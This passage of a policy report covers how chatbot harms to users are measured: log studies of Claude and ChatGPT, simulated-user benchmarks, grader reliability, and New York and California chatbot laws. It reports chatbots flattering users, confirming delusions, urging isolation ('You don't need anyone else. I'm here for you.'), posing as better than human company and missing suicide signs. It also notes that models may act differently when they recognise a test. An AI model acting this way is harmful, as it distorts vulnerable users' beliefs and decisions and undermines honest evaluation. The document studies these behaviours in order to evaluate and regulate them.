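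| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The model also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to Claude's authority in 1 in 3,900. The model found disempowerment potential more often when these conditions were more severe.

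About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of Claude's use. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to companion apps, where far more of the conversation is personal. Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at Claude's low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

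Some conversations also showed signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it drafted, and many regretted it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the problem, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

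Users usually asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom objected to them. When Claude validated a doubtful belief, users tended to build on it and ask again, and in most of these clusters the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Dohnány and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which was found here in real use. The EU's ban on manipulation would be hard to apply here, because a regulator would have to explain why giving people the answer they requested is a manipulative technique. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily ceding their judgment, but it also accepts that Claude went along with them instead of redirecting them, and a company can change that behavior through training.

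### Ratings and the trend over time

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but it remained above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings might therefore learn about actions that users regret but miss false beliefs that they still hold.

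OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 showed the danger of training on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, had the same weakness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the preference model favored. Selecting its favorites barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model did better than users' ratings alone would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

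Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so the change of topics cannot fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

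Alternatively, better models may have changed which conversations people rated. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 disempowering ones and 300 complaints about faulty code. If improvements to the model eliminate 200 of the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5 percent to 6.25 percent, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring but weak evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful.

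### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show possible signs of three problems in a given week, and the percentage of messages that do. The last column below is the user percentage multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
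|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

People often confuse the share of users with the share of messages. If 10,000 people each sent 100 messages a week, OpenAI's rates for emotional attachment would mean that 15 of the people and 300 of the million messages showed signs of it. Anyone who read 0.03 percent as a share of users would count three people instead of 15. The suicide figures also use different definitions, since the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

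Weekly figures also leave out how long a problem lasts. If the same 1.2 million people showed heightened attachment every week, the total for the year would still be 1.2 million, and many of those people would probably be dependent. If they were different people each week, the total would be about 62 million, most of whom may just have had a bad few days. OpenAI could tell which is happening by counting how many weeks each account was flagged, without publishing anything about an individual.

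OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February. At the earlier rates, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. But the rates may have changed along with ChatGPT and its users, and OpenAI had warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

Logs are better suited to measuring how a model behaves. After updating GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI estimated from actual use that replies violating its standards had fallen by 65 percent in conversations about self-harm and by about 80 percent in those showing emotional reliance. But OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

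### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier identifies 560 of them (80 percent). If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The company would report a rate of 0.16 percent when the true rate was 0.07 percent, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. False alarms distort published estimates, and in live monitoring they can lead a company to intervene with someone who is fine.

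The same problem could affect the disempowerment study. Its rate for severe distortion of beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screening. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 percent of the screened conversations as severe, those errors could account for nearly all of the 1,140. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. That is respectable for a subjective task, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 percent. By the rule of three, even perfect agreement would leave open an error rate of up to 6 percent.

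In a separate check, the first screening also missed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

Cluster descriptions are even less reliable. Anthropic tells researchers that Claude tends to "assume the worst" when describing clusters, so it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic also advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. The finding that distortions of belief usually grew during a conversation comes from these descriptions, so it deserves less confidence than the overall rates.

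Researchers can catch a classifier's false positives by reading the messages it flags. Moore and colleagues, who had permission to read the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, did this for the most sensitive categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence. Reading flagged messages does not reveal the ones a classifier missed, such as those that refer to suicide with a euphemism.

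### What a whole history adds

Participants in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A study that sampled one conversation from each person would have missed nearly all of these conversations.

Some behavior can be understood only by looking at multiple conversations together. Several participants believed that their chatbot had a unique personality and feared losing it, so they pasted special messages into new chats to bring it back. One such message might look like a line from a fantasy game, but dozens over several months suggest a strong attachment. Moore and colleagues also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as they did otherwise. Romance may have kept people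 talking, or the people most absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn it romantic.

A study of single conversations could easily miss the woman who suspects her coworkers. If she opens a new chat every evening and Claude tells her each time that her worry is understandable, every conversation might be rated mild. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its product as well as its research. It says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. OpenAI likewise calls recognizing risk that "only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge.

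Even with a complete chat history, researchers would sometimes have to ask the user what happened. If a man who depends on a chatbot stops mentioning his brother, the two may have lost touch, or they may have made up, so he no longer has anything to complain about.

### Who gets to study the logs

Companies decide who may study their conversation records and which questions researchers may ask. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for outside access and that policies in the United Kingdom and the United States did not require it. Privacy is a good reason for caution about sharing conversations, but companies sometimes let people read them. Citing leaked documents, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to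 help improve OpenAI's models.

Anthropic (2026) tested a way for outside researchers to study conversations with Claude. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the teams only aggregate results. It could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being embarrassing. The Oxford team's early results indicate that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, though cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies.

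This is progress, since outsiders chose the questions. But Anthropic chose the outsiders, and they could not read any Claude conversations to check the tool's classifications. Each study also used a separate random sample, so nobody could follow a user from one month to the next. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections before supporting research that tracked users over time.

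Consent would solve part of this problem. A company could ask adult users for permission to keep a year of their conversations and to send them a short monthly survey about loneliness, time with friends and important decisions. Independent researchers could then compare the surveys with the chats in a secure facility. They should read a sample of the conversations the classifier passed as well as those it flagged, to learn what it misses. Volunteers would not be typical users, and people in the middle of a delusion might be especially unlikely to sign up. But researchers could see whether a change in the chats came before or after a change in the person's life.

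Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. Such cases could reveal early warning signs that don't appear in lawsuits or news stories. Regulators could also start with simpler data that require no transcripts. Colorado's attorney general, who may demand extra metrics from chatbot operators, could ask how many accounts showed signs of crisis in one week of the year and how many did in ten weeks.

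## Tests with simulated users

Chat logs record what happened to real people, but researchers cannot rerun a crisis with a different chatbot to see whether it would have done better. They can approximate this with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in conversation with the model being tested. In recent tests, leading models usually offered some support, but many also encouraged users to keep talking or presented themselves as better listeners than people. Such tests are good for comparing models but are much weaker evidence of how often chatbots hurt people, because simulated users cannot be harmed.

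### How evaluators build a test

A test needs a persona, a scenario, a model to play the user, a model to test, a grader, and a rule for turning the grader's judgments into a score. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such tests. It starts with 809 metrics, each describing a behavior that a model should show or avoid, such as encouraging contact with other people or using pet names. A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on all 4,854 versions produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

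The simulated user's instructions give it a background, a reason for talking to the chatbot, and a hidden aim of provoking the failure the metric describes. They also include "anchors", actions to take at particular turns, such as objecting to the last reply or revealing an important fact. Between anchors, the simulated user responds freely. Anchors make the test more consistent across models. When the researchers repeated the same conversations, pairs of runs covered different planned points 6.1 percent of the time with anchors and 18.9 percent without.

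The grader, another language model, reads the finished conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred. It is not given the simulated user's instructions or told whether the behavior is supposed to be good or bad.

In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between a secure job with few prospects and a better one in another city, where housing cost more and family would be far away. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra began well, offering a way to weigh the options and asking about money, career growth and whether the move could be reversed. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned this sudden change, Terra said it had been too certain and returned to discussing the tradeoffs.

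ImpactBench's grader read the whole conversation and failed Terra for making the choice on the user's behalf. A grader who scored only the final reply would probably have passed it, since by then Terra was again helping the user decide. Either verdict is defensible, because a real person might have turned the job down before Terra corrected itself, or might have learned something from seeing the correction.

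Averaging the scores of all the replies would give the same result for a model that started badly and improved as for one that started well and deteriorated, if both gave the same number of bad replies. The deteriorating model is more worrying for a user who is becoming dependent, because nothing suggests that it would have stopped deteriorating when the test ended. A useful score therefore has to record when each failure happened and whether the model corrected it. Even with such a score, a six-turn test may cover only ten minutes, which is a very small part of a user's trajectory.

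### How current models score

Across all ten models, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the conversations that tested for it. Models avoided undesirable behavior in only 53.1 percent. Terra did best on both measures, with 75.1 and 68.4 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 59.2 and 29.8 percent. The models differed much more in how often they avoided undesirable behavior than in how often they showed desirable behavior.

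Scores for emotional dependence were lower. On 12 metrics for behavior that might encourage it, the models passed an average of 35 percent of conversations, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, passed 59.7 percent. The models invited the user to continue or come back in all but 1.7 percent of conversations. In another conversation, a user complained that her sister had responded to her stress with unwanted advice, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It had also told her that it lacked human empathy.

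These scores come from deliberately hard tests. Reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 percent of the conversations they sampled. The researchers therefore warn against reading the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use. Some metrics may also be faulty. No model passed a single conversation on a set of seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, and the researchers want to audit those metrics before attributing the failures to the models.

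*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used messages closer to those people actually send. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break one of their rules for social behavior. Among other things, the rules prohibit flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships. The researchers kept 322 real openings and had language models write 647 more by adapting real messages. Each tested model writes one reply to each opening, so the main test needs no simulated user. A grader then checks the reply against the rules that older models had broken when answering the same message.

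Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, failed 13.8 percent of the checks. Nineteen months earlier, Grok 3 had failed 67.3 percent, so a company can reduce this behavior quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 percent, although both are more capable than Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks. The failure rates of DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60 percent. Giving an earlier Claude model more time to reason made almost no difference. Grok 4.7 still failed 53.1 percent of the checks on whether it made clear that it was AI when a user seemed to be treating it as a person.

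### Simulations of people in distress

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika as a paying customer would use it. They created nine personas. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and one was an "incel", a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them. Each persona spent some time getting to know Replika before the risky scenarios began, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently. A second model checked the simulated user's messages and returned any that were out of character for rewriting.

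The grader classed 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. It found no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9 percent were harmful in a scenario where a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people. One of them read, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Replika seems to handle an explicit crisis better than the isolation that may come before one, but the scenario percentages are rough because each scenario produced only a few dozen replies. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7 percent of replies were harmful.

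An earlier study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), found a similar weakness. It began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to suicide, psychosis, violence or another serious outcome. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote the users' messages following clinical models of how each condition develops. Four models produced 157,054 replies, and a grader judged whether each reply after the opening small talk made harm more or less likely.

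The grader judged that 37 percent made it more likely. Models generally did worse at the early stages, when signs of distress were indirect. GPT-5's replies were harmful 20.8 percent of the time at the first stage and 6.9 percent at the fourth. In one suicide scenario, a user described setting up automatic bill payments and leaving important papers in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 called this "a very practical thing to do" and missed the warning sign.

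GPT-5 wrote all the simulated users' messages in advance, so the users got worse no matter what the chatbot replied. Even if a chatbot's third reply would have persuaded a lonely man to phone his brother, his tenth message would show him just as alone. The study can therefore show how models respond at each stage of a crisis, but not whether they push anyone toward the next stage. The grader also read a summary of each scenario that included the expected outcome, which may have made it harsher on early replies that would have seemed reasonable at the time.

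### How much a single reply reveals

Testing one reply is much cheaper than testing a conversation, so companies need to know how much the shorter test misses. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, found that it can miss a lot. They used steering vectors, the technique from the trial of relationship-seeking models, to push three small open models toward harmful traits such as reinforcing paranoia and romanticizing attachment. A grader then scored the models' replies to people in distress from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). These are the averages for the ordinary models and the most strongly steered versions:

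| Model | One reply, ordinary | One reply, steered | 20 turns, ordinary | 20 turns, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

In the longer test, the steered models' scores fell significantly after the second turn. Each turn was one sentence from a real person's message, so nobody was reacting to the chatbot. The steered models, especially the smallest, also became less coherent in the longer test, which may explain some of their low scores.

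Huang and colleagues provide the main evidence for the cheaper test. They took 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule, and had 16 models write their own reply at every turn. The models ranked in a similar order to the one on opening messages, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best. The researchers have not published these conversations, so neither company could have trained its model on the test.

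Models broke more rules in the longer conversations. Grok 4.7's failure rate rose from 13.8 to 20.1 percent of checks. But a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, so more replies give it more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 13.8 percent chance of breaking a rule, about 26 percent of two-reply conversations (1 − 0.862²) would include at least one violation. Grok's increase is therefore not evidence that its later replies were worse than its first.

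The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chia and colleagues' ordinary models scored about the same over 20 turns as on single replies. Their steered models already did clearly worse on single replies, so the longer test mostly magnified a fault that the shorter one had found. In the 2025 simulations, models tended to improve as conversations went on, because the users' distress became easier to recognize. How the conversation changes matters more than the number of turns, which is only a rough guide to that change.

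The type of single-turn test also matters. When Chia and colleagues gave their steered models AdvBench, a standard set of 520 dangerous requests, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1.5 percent of them. A company that tested only with dangerous requests would have concluded that these models were safe.

Huang and colleagues' ranking also had important exceptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. The opening-message scores would therefore have misled anyone using them to judge either model.

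A ranking of models doesn't show whether a bad opening reply makes later failures more likely in the same conversation. Huang and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call the persistence relative risk. Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations with a bad opening reply fail again later, and that 20 of 100 with a good opening reply fail for the first time later. The ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Checking the opening replies would identify 60 of the 80 conversations with later failures, but it would miss the 20 that most resemble a long relationship with a chatbot that begins with homework help.

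A company could sensibly test a model's opening replies after every small update, since this takes only an afternoon, and test long conversations only for major releases. The short test can show that an update has made the model more flattering.

The five designs are useful for different purposes:

| Test | Source of the user's messages | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | A model that reacts to each reply | Comparing models under pressure |
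| EUDAIMONIA | Real users, and models adapting their messages | Comparing successive releases |
| Juneja and Lomidze | A model that reacts to each reply | Finding faults in a finished app |
| The 2025 simulations | A model writing in advance | Comparing replies at different stages of a crisis |
| Chia and colleagues | Sentences from real messages | Checking whether a test can detect a harmful model |

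### Whether simulated users behave like people

Simulated users imitate people poorly on practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulated users in coding and writing. Combining two simulated users that behaved differently came closer to the range of real users than either did alone.

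Better instructions may not make simulated users much more realistic. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model asked to play someone using a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers told it to be terse and showed it real examples, but a classifier could still tell its sessions from real ones most of the time.

None of these three studies involved people in distress, and simulated users may imitate them better or worse than they imitate the people who were studied. Juneja and Lomidze had a clinical psychologist choose the most plausible description of each persona. The simulated users also filled in standard questionnaires, and the depressed personas scored as severely depressed. This shows that the model can answer a questionnaire as a depressed person would, but it is little evidence of how such a person would react to the chatbot's fortieth reassurance.

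Human judges are easily convinced that simulated users are realistic. Internal reviewers rated 81 percent of a sample of ImpactBench's simulated users as somewhat or very realistic. When Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one from a real user and one adapted, and asked which was real, they chose correctly only 29 percent of the time. But a message can pass this test even if the simulated user would behave quite unlike a person over the following week.

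The errors could bias scores in either direction. A simulated user that is too cooperative makes the chatbot's job easier, while one secretly instructed to provoke a failure makes it harder. These tests also omit things real people do, such as closing the app in anger and coming back a week later. Researchers could check how much this matters by comparing simulated conversations with chat logs that people have agreed to share, like those of the 19 people in the study of delusional spirals.

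### Whether graders get it right

A model can apply a written rule about as consistently as people do, though not every rule. In a sample of 180 replies, Huang and colleagues' model grader agreed with human annotators 82.2 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 86.7 percent of the time. For flattery, the figures were 70 percent for the grader and 90 percent for the annotators. Deciding when praise is excessive seems to be hard to automate, which is a problem for tests of sycophancy.

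The choice of grader can also change a score substantially. When grading the same replies for attempts to prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3 percent. The overall ranking of models barely changed, so rankings are more reliable than failure rates. A law that set a maximum failure rate would also have to name the grader.

A model used as a grader may give higher scores to models related to it. ImpactBench's grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested, and it came second to Terra, another version of GPT-5.6. Huang and colleagues estimated that this bias adds a few points at most in their own test. A bias of that size would make little difference to DeepSeek's standing, since it was far behind, but it could account for some of Terra's lead over Claude Sonnet 5.

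High accuracy can be misleading when harmful replies are uncommon. Juneja and Lomidze's grader matched their own labels for 86.8 percent of 250 exchanges. If about 15 percent of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a grader that called every reply harmless would have been right about 85 percent of the time. To judge the grader, readers need to know how many of the harmful replies it caught.

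A grader that agrees with researchers may still disagree with clinicians. Huang and colleagues' annotators came from their own research group, and the 2025 simulations leave comparison with clinical experts to future work. ImpactBench recruited 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and well-being. Its grader matched the majority's verdict in 83.3 percent of the cases that several experts reviewed, but pairs of experts agreed on only 44 to 73 percent, depending on the metric. The clinicians who advised OpenAI also often disagreed about which replies were desirable, and a better grader cannot resolve disagreement among experts.

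### What a good score would mean

A model may behave better if it recognizes a test. ImpactBench's developers tried to remove clues from the conversations but could not determine how often models noticed they were being tested. They add that a model might also misbehave because it recognizes a test and plays along. If a classifier can distinguish simulated users from real ones, as *AutoSim*'s results suggest, a leading model may be able to as well. Real messages reduce this risk, which is another advantage of Huang and colleagues' approach.

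A good score also does not mean that users will be better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics proxies and say that six turns cannot represent dependence or changes in belief. Huang and colleagues do not claim that a single rule-breaking reply harms anyone. They chose their rules partly because psychologists have long linked flattery, agreement and self-disclosure to liking and attachment between people.

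The four-week trial of relationship-seeking models only partly supports that choice, because those models increased attachment without clearly affecting emotional or social health. A poor score on these behaviors is therefore a reasonable sign that users may become attached, but a much less certain sign that they will be harmed. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to models with high or low scores and following them for several months. If both groups fared equally well, the benchmark would be measuring conversational style rather than harm.

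ImpactBench also tested models through their programming interfaces (APIs), without the memory, safeguards and other features of the finished apps. A company could therefore improve its app, or make it riskier by adding a memory feature, without changing the model's score.

Companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its risks. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's multi-turn self-harm scores until it released its next major model, GPT-5. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that such documentation generally lacks standard measures of effects on people, and that developers write it themselves. They propose a public "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. On their label, GPT-5.6 Luna got a B− overall and an F for promoting learning.

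Letter grades are easy to read, but a regulator would need more detail. A useful system card would state who or what played the user, how many turns the conversations had, which model graded them and how often clinicians agreed with its grades. It would also report failures by turn, so that readers could tell whether a model recovered from a mistake or kept getting worse.

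## New York, California and the state laws on chatbot behavior

Several US states now prohibit some of the behavior that these tests measure, such as flattery and claims to have feelings, at least when the user is a child. An operator's duties under these laws depend on what its chatbot does and who is talking to it, not on whether anyone has made a decision about the user. New York's newest law goes furthest in regulating ordinary conversation, while California's newest relies more on companies to find and reduce risks before release. Both mainly protect children, and adults still get little more than notices and crisis referrals.

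### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051-B on October 28, 2026. It applies to any "covered AI companion", which the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Despite the word "companion", this definition includes ChatGPT, whether a child uses it to study chemistry or to seek comfort.

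Operators may not give users under 18 any of twelve features, which fall into three groups:

- **Content.** The chatbot may not endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse. It also may not produce sexually explicit material.
- **Relational behavior.** It may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, mislead minors about being a machine, or claim a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or bring up the user's feelings unprompted. It may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help, or put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
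- **Memory.** It may not use health or personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

Prohibited content is the easiest to prove. An investigator can open an account as a 15-year-old, ask about self-harm and save the reply, or a parent can hand over a child's chat log. But the law prohibits "design features", so an operator could argue that one bad reply in a million conversations is a malfunction, not a design feature. The attorney general could respond by repeating the test, since few judges would call it a malfunction if the chatbot gave a dangerous reply in 30 of 100 attempts.

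A claim to be human is about as easy to prove, but flattery is harder to prove because someone has to decide when praise is excessive. Huang and colleagues' automated grader was unreliable on flattery, so the attorney general would probably need people to read the replies. Sycophancy is easier to test for, because an investigator can describe the same quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees both times. Enforcing the rule on engagement would probably require internal records, because chat logs don't show what a company prioritized in training.

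Some of the relational rules, read literally, prohibit replies that most parents would welcome. A chatbot could not play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, because it would be presenting itself as a human character. It also could not tell a student which of her two opening paragraphs it prefers.

The rule on unprompted questions about feelings could do more damage. Suppose a girl mentions that she has stopped seeing her friends and then asks for help with algebra. A good reply might ask how she is doing, but a cautious operator could train its chatbot not to ask, because the question goes beyond a direct response to her request. In tests with simulated users, models already did worst when signs of distress were indirect.

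Only the memory rule depends on a user's history. According to WSHU (2025), Hochul had complained a year earlier that companions store users' preferences and are designed to keep people engaged. An investigator could easily test the rule by posing as a child, mentioning her parents' divorce on Monday and asking for weekend plans on Tuesday. If the reply refers to the divorce, the operator has probably broken the law.

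However, the rule has no exception for safety. A chatbot that learned yesterday about a boy's peanut allergy could not use this when he asks for a cookie recipe today. It also could not use last night's mention of suicidal thoughts to interpret this morning's message. An operator might argue that separate monitoring software is not a feature of the chatbot, but the law does not settle the point. The rule's benefit is also uncertain, because memory made little difference to adults' attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

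None of the twelve rules requires proof that a child is dependent or has suffered harm, so they are much easier to enforce than the EU's ban on manipulation. For the same reason, a chatbot could comply with all twelve even if a child spends every evening talking to it.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

Operators may offer the twelve features to adults, but only after checking their age by a permitted method. Users cannot pass the check just by declaring that they are adults, unless the attorney general's rules allow it. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that lets users stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. An adult who refuses the check has to use the children's version.

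The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each flattering reply to a child counts separately, a thousand replies could lead to penalties of up to $25 million.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare. Nine weeks may be enough to add an age check, but it is very little time to retrain a model to stop flattering people.

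### California's move from reminders to risk assessments

California's first companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, dates from October 2025. The bill, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis hotline or text line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

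The legislature also passed a much stricter bill that year, AB 1064. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), it would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. AB 1064's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The California State Assembly records that the two organizations halted the effort after other child-safety advocates objected to both the measure and how they had proposed it.

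Newsom signed the replacement, Senate Bill 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator must describe how it tested for each covered harm and cite the benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it found.

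If a company skipped an important test, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic ChatGPT update, the document it must write before release would show the omission. But the law does not set a passing score, so a company could comply by running a weak test and describing it accurately.

The definition of harm may matter more than the testing requirements. Psychological or emotional harm counts only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable" and would affect "a reasonable child". A company could argue that harm limited to children who were already depressed does not meet this definition. That argument could also work for dependence, which may develop mainly in lonely or anxious children, but not for self-harm, because the separate category of physical harm does not mention a reasonable child.

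Operators that allow children must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior. These include encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming a special relationship with them, discouraging breaks, and praising them out of proportion to the context. Default settings that only a parent can change turn off notifications and memory between conversations and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The memory rule has some exceptions for users aged 16 and over and, unlike New York's, lets the chatbot remember information needed for safety.

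The time limits are among the few provisions in these laws that directly restrict how much someone uses a chatbot. The daily limit would have roughly halved the time Adam's parents say he was spending on ChatGPT by March 2025. But it counts time spent on homework as well as time spent confiding in the chatbot, and it applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

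When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law says an operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators must alert parents, which leaves out the second option. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

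### What California's audits will check

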